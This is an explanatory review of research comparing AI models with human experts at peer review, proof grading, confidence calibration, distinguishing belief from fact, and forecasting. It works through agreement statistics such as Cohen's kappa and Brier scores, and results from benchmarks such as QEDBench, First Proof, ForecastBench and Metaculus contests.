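Human referees can also be deceived, and none of these studies gave human referees and machines the same deceptive papers. It is therefore plausible but unproven that humans resist manipulation better. Part of that advantage would come from the secrecy and variety of human panels. Journals could get some of the same protection by using several different models and not disclosing which ones.

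### Flaws that nobody planted

A test with planted errors can cover only the kinds of error somebody has thought of. The CRED codebook states this explicitly, and Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott expect the codebook to grow the way classifications of disease have. But a reviewer's most valuable objection may be one that isn't on any list, such as the discovery that two measures everyone treats as equivalent actually differ.

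Researchers can study such errors by using papers that turned out to be wrong. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tests models on papers withdrawn from arXiv, a public store of research manuscripts. Its researchers want models to check quality rather than write full reviews, which would leave human referees more time for matters such as novelty and significance. The errors in withdrawn papers are real rather than planted, but they are ones that somebody noticed and was willing to admit, so the subtlest are probably missing.

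Fabricated data are harder to detect than planted errors, which usually conflict with something else in the paper or with an accepted rule of method. A competent fraudster makes sure that the tables add up and the method is correct. To expose the fraud, a checker may need the raw data, hospital records or the same author's other papers, none of which come with the manuscript.

Ordinary peer review performs badly here too. *Detecting errors, fabrication, and misconduct in clinical trials* (Jané and Mvududu, 2026) describes an initiative that audits published trials. Its first two audits found 139 violations of research integrity, and 26 clinical guidelines and 94 systematic reviews had cited those trials. An investigator who can demand the original records has an advantage over any reader of the manuscript, human or machine, but that advantage comes from access and authority rather than better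 judgement.

There may be no ground truth against which to score judgements of novelty and importance. King and Worthington cite earlier work in which models failed to recognise or reward novelty, which would be a serious fault in a referee. But human judgements are inconsistent too. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had two committees independently review about a tenth of its submissions. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, as Kim and colleagues recount. When scientists in their own study rated the importance of the same criticism on a three-level scale, they agreed only 60% of the time.

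A model that disagrees with a committee about which papers matter could therefore be wrong, or it could be disagreeing only as much as another committee would. Later events would be a better standard. Researchers could ask referees and models to predict which findings other laboratories will replicate, or which papers people will still use in ten years, and then compare the predictions with what happens.

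## Tests on mathematical proofs graded by experts

Mathematical proofs are a cleaner test of checking than most research papers, because whether a step follows from the earlier ones has a definite answer, whereas scientists may never agree on how important a paper is. Proofs are also hard to check, because a single false step can invalidate one that is otherwise correct. Proofs in ordinary language leave some steps for the reader to fill in, so a checker has to decide whether each missing step is easy to prove, hard to prove or false.

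Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, give an example from quantum field theory. The question was whether a certain probability distribution and a shifted copy of it assign probability zero to the same events, and the correct answer is that they do not. The model's argument began with the false claim that the distribution has the same probability-zero events as a simpler one. The model called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory" but gave no proof or citation. The rest of the argument follows correctly from that claim to the wrong answer, so a reader who accepted the claim would find no other error.

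A formal proof checker would have stopped at the unproved sentence, but it can check only arguments that someone has translated into its formal language. According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), a checker also does only one of the five jobs editors give a referee, and part of another. Researchers have therefore tested whether language models can grade proofs written for human readers.

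### From experts' grades to a score for machines

Researchers build these tests by collecting proofs, usually written by models, and asking specialists to grade them against a rubric that lists what earns or loses marks. Models then grade the same proofs, and the researchers measure how closely the models' grades match the specialists'.

In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) reworded 272 problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate mathematics to make published solutions harder to recall, then had five models write proofs. Forty-eight specialists spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs. Where possible, two specialists graded each problem independently and a third settled their disagreements. Scores ran from 0 to 1, and a proof needed 0.9 to pass, which allowed small faults of exposition but not a serious gap in the logic.

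The specialists passed 67.7% of the proofs. Among the seven model judges, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro matched them best across fields. It passed 74.1% of all the proofs, including 38.0% of those the specialists had failed. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8% of the proofs the specialists had failed. DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate of 72.2% was closest to the specialists' rate, partly because its mistakes offset each other. It passed 39.6% of the proofs they had failed and failed 12.3% of those they had passed.

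The published rates imply roughly the following results for GPT-5.2 Pro on 1,000 such proofs:

| | GPT-5.2 Pro passes | GPT-5.2 Pro fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists pass | 618 | 59 | 677 |
| Specialists fail | 123 | 200 | 323 |
| Total | 741 | 259 | 1,000 |

The model and the specialists agree on 818 proofs, or 81.8%. Some of that agreement would occur even if the model had not read the proofs. A judge that passed 74.1% of them at random would join the specialists in passing 0.677 × 0.741, or 50.2%, and in failing 0.323 × 0.259, or 8.4%. Chance alone therefore produces about 58.5% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the judge covers. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

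κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.818 − 0.585) / (1 − 0.585) ≈ 0.56.

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Values from 0.4 to 0.6 are commonly called "moderate" and values from 0.6 to 0.8 "substantial". Kappa does not distinguish passing a bad proof from failing a good one, although the difference usually matters to anyone relying on the verdict. In this example, one in six of the proofs the model passes is bad.

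Plain kappa also ignores the size of a disagreement, which is a drawback when marks run from 0 to 7. Quadratic weighted kappa counts each disagreement by the square of the gap between the two marks:

weighted κ = 1 − (average squared gap observed) / (average squared gap expected by chance).

Suppose an expert gives four proofs 0, 2, 5 and 7 points, and a machine gives them 1, 1, 6 and 6. The two never give the same mark, so plain kappa is 0. But the squared gap between their marks averages 1, and it would average 13.5 if the marks were paired at random. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 1/13.5, or about 0.93.

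### Olympiad proofs with planted errors

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, used weighted kappa to compare machines with experts. They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and planted errors that should lower the mark by a chosen number of points under the official-style marking scheme. Two experts independently graded the resulting 48 flawed or partly flawed solutions. The weighted kappa between the two experts was 0.76. They gave exactly the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time.

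No model reached 0.70, even with a correct solution and the marking scheme. Without these aids, the best model reached 0.53, since it had to solve each problem itself before it could grade anyone else's solution. Experts would presumably do worse without the aids too, but their single score of 0.76 doesn't show by how much. Their lead of at least 0.06 with the aids is also uncertain, because all 48 solutions come from six problems.

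Ospanov and colleagues then improved the grading without changing the models. Their grader, MABGrader, treats the eight possible marks as slot machines, and the model as a gambler who must divide a limited number of pulls between machines that have paid well and machines it has hardly tried. The model first writes a defence of each mark. Acting as a judge, it then repeatedly picks one of the marks and rates how fair its defence is. At round *t* it picks the mark with the highest value of

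average rating so far + *c*√(2 ln *t* / *N*),

where *N* is the number of times it has already examined that mark and *c* sets how much it favours neglected ones. Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from 0.46 with ordinary majority voting to 0.63 with this method, and Qwen3.5-27B rose from 0.41 to 0.57 when the voting used the best of three prompts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was already at 0.66 and stayed there. So part of the machines' deficit came from asking for a mark outright, though the new method needs a reference solution, which nobody has for a new theorem.

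The team also had Claude Opus 4.6 plant errors in proofs, criticise the results and revise them until they deserved the intended mark. Training on these adversarial proofs raised the weighted kappa of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, from 0.02 to 0.35 on proofs of the same type. The researchers left Opus 4.6 out of the comparison of graders so that it would not grade its own work.

A live contest tests model graders on errors that nobody planted. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that entered the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and used model graders to choose which proofs to submit. The official graders awarded 30 points out of 42, while the model graders had estimated about 32. The whole difference came from the two problems the system failed, where the model graders gave about four points in total and the officials gave two. Some overscoring is to be expected,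 because a system that searches for proofs its graders score highly will tend to find ones whose faults they miss. Even so, the model graders rated both proofs as poor.

### When the experts disagree

In *GTBench*, Nader, Aljabea and colleagues (2026) had three experienced university graders assess proofs of 11 graduate-level results in graph theory, the mathematics of networks. Five models wrote the proofs, once when given only the question and once when also told to reason step by step. GPT-4o, the 2024 model from the abstention experiment, also graded the proofs.

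| Average kappa | Plain question | Step-by-step instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Between two experts | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Between an expert and GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.57 |

On the step-by-step proofs, the experts agreed with one another barely more than they agreed with GPT-4o, an old model. One expert agreed more with GPT-4o (kappa 0.64) than with either colleague (0.48 and 0.52). Each condition had only 55 proofs, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

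Scores are still meaningful when experts disagree, but they have to be read differently. Suppose two experts each give the right verdict on 90% of proofs, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 81% + 1% = 82% of the time. A perfect grader would agree with either expert 90% of the time. A machine that agreed with each of them 82% of the time would be as accurate as they are, if its mistakes were also independent of theirs. So a machine matches the experts when it agrees with them as often as they agree with each other, and a more accurate machine could agree with them more often.

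This reasoning fails if the experts share blind spots, because they then agree more often than their accuracy warrants, and a machine that notices something they all missed gets a lower score. Shared habits can have the same effect. One solver, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, wrote step-by-step proofs that averaged more than 7,600 words. GPT-4o accepted none of them, while the experts accepted 18%, though they complained that the core argument was hard to find. The kappa figures alone are not enough to tell whether the experts were right to accept those proofs.

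### First Proof and its referees

Course exercises and contest problems have known solutions, so they are an imperfect guide to refereeing new mathematics. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, tests machines on questions that arose in the contributors' own work and whose answers they had not published. In the first round, described in *First Proof* (2026), the organisers posted ten questions with encrypted answers and let anyone try them, but did not formally grade the attempts. OpenAI's *first proof submissions* says that people chose the best of several attempts for some problems, so the company's entries depended partly on human checking.

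The second round was far stricter. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems themselves, replaced the systems' names with animal names, and recruited 30 specialist referees to grade the 39 resulting solutions. Two or three referees read each solution and rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or deserving rejection. Revisions counted as minor if a competent mathematician could make them without further review. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems, where a pass meant minor revisions at worst.

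The referees repeatedly complained that solutions treated routine parts in great detail and rushed through the hardest steps. Some solutions appealed to "standard arguments" at the crucial point or cited papers that did not contain the result. Uneven detail misleads readers who assume that care in the easy parts means care throughout. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, told Harvard FAS that a main finding was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

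Referees sometimes gave different grades even when they agreed about the mathematics. Two referees both thought a proof was correct, but one called the solution essentially flawless while the other asked for minor revisions because some of the wording was hard to follow. A kappa statistic would count this as a disagreement, just as it would if one referee had missed a false lemma. Asking graders about particular steps, as well as for an overall grade, would distinguish the two cases.

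In the third round, held in October 2026, an academic system called ProofCouncil passed on nine of ten new problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed on seven, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026). The paper warns against pooling the rounds because both the problems and the scoring had changed. Referees now scored solutions from −1 to 1, so a system could do worse by submitting a bad proof than by submitting nothing. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege, a system running on Claude Opus 5.5, withheld its answers to five problems. Three of the five proofs it did submit passed, so its own checks had let through two that did not satisfy the referees.

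### Scoring machines against the errors that referees found

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) uses the second round's referee reports to test how well machines detect errors. The test excluded one system whose proofs were full of errors, and kept only solutions that every referee had rated essentially flawless or every referee had sent back for major revisions. That left 16 proofs, of which 3 were correct and 13 contained a total of 24 separate errors. A machine grader had to quote the faulty passage and explain what was wrong with it.

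When GPT-5.5 checked each proof as a whole, it found 54% of the errors, and 76% of the problems it flagged matched one of those errors. When it first rewrote the proof as a set of small blocks, it found 66% of the errors with about the same precision. Each block contains its assumptions, its conclusion and the reasoning between them. The model checks each block separately, assuming that any other blocks it depends on are correct. Repeated runs raised the share of errors found to 71%.

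The method helps catch errors that involve two distant parts of a proof. In one Olympiad solution, an early step shows that a set cannot contain both a number and its negative. A later step treats this as if it meant that all the non-zero numbers in the set have the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. This error is easy to miss when the two statements are several pages apart, but obvious when they appear together in a block.

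The improvement from 54% to 66% amounts to about three of the 24 errors. The researchers also chose the proofs in a way that excluded borderline cases, which would probably have been the hardest to grade.

Barkallah and colleagues treat the referees' list of errors as complete and count every other alarm as false. But the referees may have missed some errors or, as some of the *BMJ* reviewers perhaps did, stopped looking once they had found a fatal flaw. Suppose a machine found all 24 listed errors and five real ones that the referees had overlooked. Its measured precision would be 24/29, or 83%, while a machine that found only the 24 listed errors would score 100%. The referees have perfect recall because the list consists of what they found. The test can therefore measure how much of the referees' work a machine reproduces, but not whether it is better than they are at finding errors.

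A second collection from the same researchers contains 100 mathematics papers whose authors later announced corrections to 109 errors. GPT-5.4 mini missed roughly 40% of these errors even after eight attempts, and flagged several other possible errors per paper. Barkallah and colleagues accept that some of these may be real errors missing from the labels, since authors disclose only the errors they know about. The papers' authors had also missed the 109 known errors when they first posted their work, so a careful human reader would not score 100% either.

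### Stricter graders in the Ramanujan Challenge

*Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) tests the newest model graders. The Ramanujan Challenge invited the public to prove formulas for mathematical constants such as π, using any AI tools they liked. It drew 228 submissions containing 4,802 pages of proofs and more than a million lines of code. For the eight main questions, the organisers analysed 137 submissions and rated each proof as correct, partial or having major issues. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna then graded the proofs, first directly and then with a pipeline. The pipeline ran the code, summarised the code and the written proof separately, and listed conflicts between them.

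| Average of the three model graders | Proofs, direct | Proofs, pipeline | Code, direct | Code, pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human verdict | 66.2% | 63.3% | 54.2% | 63.3% |
| Kappa | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Wrongly called correct, share of all verdicts | 7.1% | 4.9% | 23.6% | 11.7% |

The false-acceptance rates in the last row are shares of all verdicts, whereas the 38.0% for GPT-5.2 Pro is a share of the bad proofs alone, so comparing them directly exaggerates the difference. The organisers judged 83 of the 137 proofs less than fully correct. As a share of those 83, the false acceptances are about 12% without the pipeline and 8% with it. For code, the corresponding figures are about 30% and 15%.

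Because of this strictness, the graders also downgraded 28.4% of the correct proofs without the pipeline and 35.8% with it. GPT-5.2 Pro had failed only about 9% of the good proofs in its test. The proofs and grading scales differ too much for this comparison to show that newer models are better judges, but the results do suggest that model graders need not pass bad proofs too readily. A pipeline can shift the balance between passing bad proofs and marking down good ones, and a journal might choose a different balance from a teacher.

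The human verdicts are also less independent here than in the other studies. One person graded each part of a submission, with summaries from Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and help from OpenAI's Codex. If a summary misled the grader and a model in the same way, the test would record agreement. No second expert graded the same proofs, so nobody knows whether two people would have agreed much more often than 66% of the time.

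### How far the experts still lead

The QEDBench results by field are the best indication of where people have an advantage. In combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct a new object, Llama 4 Maverick's marks on a scale from 0 to 1 averaged 0.36 higher than the specialists', and Qwen 2.5 Max's averaged 0.30 higher. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 marked about 0.15 lower than the specialists, apparently because they penalised routine omissions that any expert would fill in. The specialists were better at telling which gaps matter. Telling GPT-5.2 Pro to apply a stricter rubric hardly changed how well its marks tracked the specialists'.

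Banerjee and Bhattacharjee's audit shows why some gaps are hard to detect. They examined eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, and each contained at least one essential claim without support. They then built a tool that searches for phrases such as "well known" and asks a small model whether the claim needs a proof. It caught the problem in four of the eight. In most of the others, Gemini had applied a real result where its conditions did not hold, without using any of the phrases the tool searches for. A checker has to know those conditions and compare them with the case at hand to catch this error. Eight proofs by a weak model are little evidence of how common the error is, but the First Proof referees also found citations that did not support the claims resting on them.

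On the evidence so far, experts outperform machines mainly at rejecting fluent arguments whose hardest step is missing or misapplied. In direct comparisons, experts led by 0.06 or more in weighted kappa on Olympiad proofs, and by 0.04 to 0.18 in unweighted kappa on graph theory, where the model tested was already two years old. None of these studies reports results for GPT-6 Astra as a grader, although it proved seven of First Proof's ten latest problems. The Ramanujan organisers collected verdicts from Claude Opus 5, a stronger model than two of their three graders, but did not analyse them.

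A model that writes good proofs may still grade them poorly. Barkallah and colleagues cite a finding that Google's Gemini Deep Think, which reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO, graded Olympiad proofs with only 50% accuracy. The human lead is well supported for the models tested, but it is unknown whether humans also lead the strongest models. Nothing in these studies suggests that the lead will last, since researchers narrowed it on several tests just by changing how they asked the same model to check proofs.

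## Tests of calibration, belief and forecasting

A referee who rejects a proof can point to the step that fails, but many other judgements cannot be checked this way when they are made. If an analyst says in March that a ceasefire has a 70% chance of lasting until August, even the outcome in August will not show whether 70% was the right number. Researchers can only score many such judgements together and look for patterns.

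### Measuring confidence

To measure calibration, testers usually group answers by stated confidence and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy. For example, suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 69 right:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 15 points |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 points |

The average gap, weighted by the number of answers, is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 percentage points, all of it from overconfidence.

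*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) separates calibration from sensitivity, which is how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The model in the example has poor sensitivity. When one of its right answers is paired at random with one of its wrong answers, the right answer has the higher confidence in 34% of pairs, the wrong answer does in 17%, and the two are equal in the rest. Because sensitivity depends partly on how hard the questions are, psychologists often use the M-ratio, which expresses sensitivity relative to how well someone does the task.

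A developer can remove the overconfidence by having a program print "75%" wherever the model outputs "90%". This leaves sensitivity unchanged, because every answer stays in the same group. Poor calibration is therefore unlikely to give humans a lasting advantage, since anyone with a record of a model's past answers can correct it, though poor sensitivity would be harder to fix.

In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that large language models were reasonably well calibrated in aggregate, as Moran and Whiting recount. But *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that later training with human feedback made the probabilities GPT-4 gave for its answers less well calibrated, possibly because the reward models used in such training give confident replies higher scores.

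How testers ask for a model's confidence also affects how well calibrated it appears. Moran and Whiting cite a 2023 study in which the confidence that chat models stated as a number was sometimes better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to their answers. But a 2024 study they also cite found that stated confidence was systematically too high across prompts and models from different companies, and was a poor guide to whether an individual answer was correct. The 2026 survey *Metacognition in LLMs* still calls the findings on calibration mixed and dependent on the task.

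*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) describes research from 2024 in which people and models did the same task. Both tended to be overconfident, and their confidence could indicate about equally well which of their answers were right. So even two years ago, people had no clear general lead in knowing when they were right. Feedback and encouragement to reflect can reduce people's overconfidence, but each person has to practise, whereas a developer can correct every copy of a model at once.

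People may even be at a disadvantage when irrelevant information accompanies an argument. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people and three models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the logic of the same comments on news headlines and gave their confidence on a five-point scale. Some saw a label saying that the comments were written by a human, by an AI, or by one with help from the other. The labels biased people's judgements more than the models'. Authorship, though it can be good evidence about whether a claim is true, does not affect whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

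### Telling a belief from a fact

Weighing evidence also requires distinguishing what someone believes from what is true. A historian who writes that Ptolemy believed the sun goes round the Earth is correct, and a checker that flags her sentence as false fails to make this distinction.

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test of this distinction called KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Language Evaluation), which has 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. The questions ask what someone believes or knows, using true and false statements from ten subject areas. In one task, a speaker states a belief and the model has to confirm that she holds it. If she says she believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the right answer is that she does believe it, although the capital is Canberra.

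The models got 85.7% right when the statements were true. When the statements were false, accuracy fell as low as 54.4% on confirming a speaker's own belief. The models had particular trouble with false beliefs in the first person, which suggests that they did not simply misunderstand the word "believe". Developers train chatbots to correct users' mistakes, and a model trained this way may answer whether Sydney is the capital instead of whether the speaker believes it is. That would be a fault in deciding which question to answer, and more training on such cases might remove it.

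Models also struggled with sentences such as "James knows that Mary knows that *p*". Nobody can know something false, so this sentence implies that *p* is true. Some models did well when they only had to confirm what the sentence said, but much worse when they had to apply this rule.

These scores compare models from 2024 with an answer key, so they do not show how often people would make the same mistakes or whether models from late 2026 still make them. Most adults would presumably get the question about Sydney right, but people may also lose track of who knows what in questions with more layers. KaBLE is therefore good evidence that the models of its time had a weakness, but it only weakly supports the claim that people will keep an advantage.

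### Agreeing with experts for different reasons

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), Loru and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 405B to classify news outlets as reliable or unreliable, label their politics, and list keywords explaining each verdict. They compared the results with ratings by NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, two organisations that assess news outlets. In another part of the study, the models could look up information before deciding. Under this design, a model could reach the same verdict as the expert raters while naming different criteria.

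Such a match could come about in at least two ways. The model may be repeating what it has read about a well-known outlet's reputation, perhaps including the ratings in the test. Or it may be responding to features that are good evidence of reliability but that the experts do not list. Either could produce agreement on famous outlets, so a better test would use new outlets with no reputation, or put a respected newspaper's name above invented stories and see whether the rating falls.

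The keywords do not reliably show how the model reached its verdict either, because it can produce them after deciding in some other way. People's explanations of their own judgements can be equally unreliable. An editor checking whether a famous newspaper is trustworthy may not care how the model decided, but she should care if she is checking a week-old site that imitates a newspaper's style. A model that relies on reputation will have no information about that site, and one that relies on style will be fooled.

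### Scoring a forecast

Forecasts avoid the problem of using expert opinion as the standard, because events eventually supply the answer. The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. If *f* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, then

Brier score = (*f* − *o*)².

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25.

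Suppose the event really has probability *p*. The forecaster's average score is then

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event. The second is a penalty for stating a probability other than *p*. If *p* is 0.8, an honest forecast of 0.8 scores 0.16 on average, while forecasts of 0.6 and 1.0 both score 0.20. A forecaster who wants the best score should therefore report the probability she believes.

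The first term also makes scores from different sets of questions hard to compare. Someone who forecasts only near-certainties will score better than someone equally skilled who forecasts close elections.

*AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of 11 analyses from the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that adjusting bots' probabilities with a simple formula improved their Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. For comparison, the gap between the best model and elite human forecasters on another benchmark was 0.020 in October 2025.

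### Keeping the answers out

The quickest way to test a forecasting system is to ask about events that have already happened. But the model's training data may include the outcome, and instructing the model to ignore that information does not work reliably. A web search may also return pages written after the event.

Several early claims that AI had matched the best human forecasters relied on tests of this kind. The system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) scored 0.108 on questions whose answers were already known, against 0.111 for elite forecasters. Its developers found that 1.65% of its search results leaked later information. They also tested it on 64 unresolved questions, too few to show whether it was more or less accurate than market prices. *AI forecasting in 2026* does not accept any of these claims as conclusive.

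*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) avoids leaks by asking only about the future. Every two weeks, a program draws 1,000 questions from nine sources. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Dataset questions follow a template, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date, and ask for forecasts from 7 days to 10 years ahead. Developers receive the questions 24 hours before the deadline, so it is impractical to answer all 1,000 by hand and submit the results as a machine's.

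The human baseline comes from members of the public and from superforecasters, people who have done consistently well in forecasting competitions. Both groups answered 200 of the questions. *AIA Forecaster* notes that superforecasters are rare and that experts are often poor forecasters even in their own field, so superforecasters are a much harder standard to meet than ordinary professional judgement.

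Metaculus runs a separate series of contests between bots and ten of its best forecasters, called Pros. It hides the Pros' forecasts so that bots cannot copy them. In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and the Pros answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, so no bot could earn a place through luck on the 99 used for the comparison. It then combined each side's forecasts into a team forecast, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

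### From a clear human lead to a statistical tie

In the Metaculus series, a negative score means that the Pros did better than the bots, and zero means that they did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's score | Clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
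| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Wilson (2026) reports the last of these scores in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The Pros' lead was far too small to distinguish from chance (*p* = 0.935), but this does not prove that the two sides are equal. In spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could have been slightly better.

The bots' scores did not improve relative to the Pros for four seasons, and in mid-2025 the gap could have seemed stable. There are no scores for the second half of 2025, so the series does not show whether the bots caught up gradually or suddenly.

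Individual Pros kept a lead for longer than the team did. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. In the spring contest, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins when they won. The bots did better than the Pros on numerical questions and worse on multiple-choice ones, though there were at most a few dozen questions of each type.

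The best bots add tools and procedures to a language model. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring contest among bots, runs several kinds of news search in parallel, can take screenshots of the web pages that will decide a question, and combines several forecasts. Adding more bots to a team helped only up to a point. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 because the weak ones lowered the median.

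ForecastBench shows a similar change. In 2024 the superforecasters clearly beat the best model, and models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well as the median member of the public. By October 2025 about 20 entries had overtaken the public, but the best model's Brier score was still 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that entries from three developers were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best entry, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before.

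The institute thinks market questions are in some ways a better test of judgement than dataset questions, because they often concern one-off events. On dataset questions, a machine can look up past values and calculate how often similar changes have occurred. AI systems had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and by July, seventeen entries were ahead of them on an early leaderboard that covers only those questions.

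### A baseline from 2024

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems were being compared with human forecasts made two years earlier. The superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, mostly working alone and with little chance to update. The AI systems have since answered different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment also cites evidence from a randomised trial that forecasters do better in teams. It sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

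Metaculus's newer results answer part of this objection, because its Pros forecast the same questions as the bots in the same season and also combine their forecasts as a team. But Pros can use language models themselves. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study of 991 people in which access to a 2023 model made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. A tie in 2026 may therefore be between AI systems and people using AI, in which case unaided people would probably have lost.

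The adjustment for difficulty can also mislead readers. ForecastBench now publishes an index on which 100 means perfect foresight and 50 is the score for always saying 50%. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, reconstructs how it works for market questions:

index = 100 × (1 − √(*C* + *a*)).

Here *a* is the forecaster's average Brier score minus that of the market price on the day the forecasts were due, for the same questions. *C* is the market's average Brier score across the whole pool. For the superforecasters, *a* stays at −0.0173. In April, *C* was about 0.056, which gave them an index of 80.3. By August, harder questions had raised *C* to 0.077, and their index had fallen to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts.

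In April, Good Judgment said in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that the best AI's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters', based on index scores of 75.8 for the AI and 80.3 for the superforecasters. With August's value of *C*, the same difference in accuracy would have looked like a 33% larger error. The superforecasters' lead was real, but the percentage depended partly on the questions other forecasters were asked.

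### Forecasting or copying the market?

For each market question, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. Some models rely heavily on this price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given, and it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. A model might therefore score well on these questions only because the market prices were accurate.

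Dominus measured how much market prices help by comparing the basic models that ForecastBench runs with and without them. Without prices, these models had a median index of 51.5, barely better than always forecasting 50%. With prices they reached 68.1, but they would have scored 70.9 by copying the price every time, so they were making the market's forecasts worse.

Dominus then compared 527 entries with the market. Of these, 442 did significantly worse. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because a few of the hundreds of entries would appear to beat the market by luck. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close to doing so, with average Brier scores 0.0220 and 0.0173 better (lower) than the market's.

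The result that weakens the machines' claim to judgement also weakens the superforecasters' claim, because they saw the market prices too. One wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. If real judgement means beating a market, there is little evidence that anyone on ForecastBench has shown it. The best AI system and the best people did have similar success when their forecasts differed from the market price.

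Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system did no better than the market at forecasting US interest-rate decisions. It says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, and gives the example of September 2025, when they put the chance of a cut at 100%, the market put it in the low 90s, and the cut happened. But if the market was at 92%, the superforecasters' Brier score was only 0.0064 better than the market's. Had there been no cut, their score would have been 0.1536 worse, a difference 24 times as large. One success at 100% is therefore very weak evidence of skill.

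A more recent comparison, Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), covers 16 US Senate races in November 2026. The superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.086, against 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket, assuming that the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. No AI system took part. The races were not independent, because a national swing moves many of them together. The superforecasters had been more confident than the market about Democrats in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, and Democrats won all three, but those results may reflect a single correct judgement about the national swing.

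### Earlier predictions of parity

In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the forecaster Nate Silver expected machines to take 10 to 15 years to catch up, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one to two. The announcement of likely parity on ForecastBench came nine months after the paper, so Silver was far too pessimistic about the machines, at least on questions of this kind.

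Extending the trend did better. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute projected that parity would come in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The announcement came four months before the central date. Metaculus projected that models with a single standard prompt would beat the Pros around June 2027. Specialised bots reached a statistical tie about a year before that, but *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that a good system around a model is equivalent to nine months of model progress, so the projection may still be roughly right.

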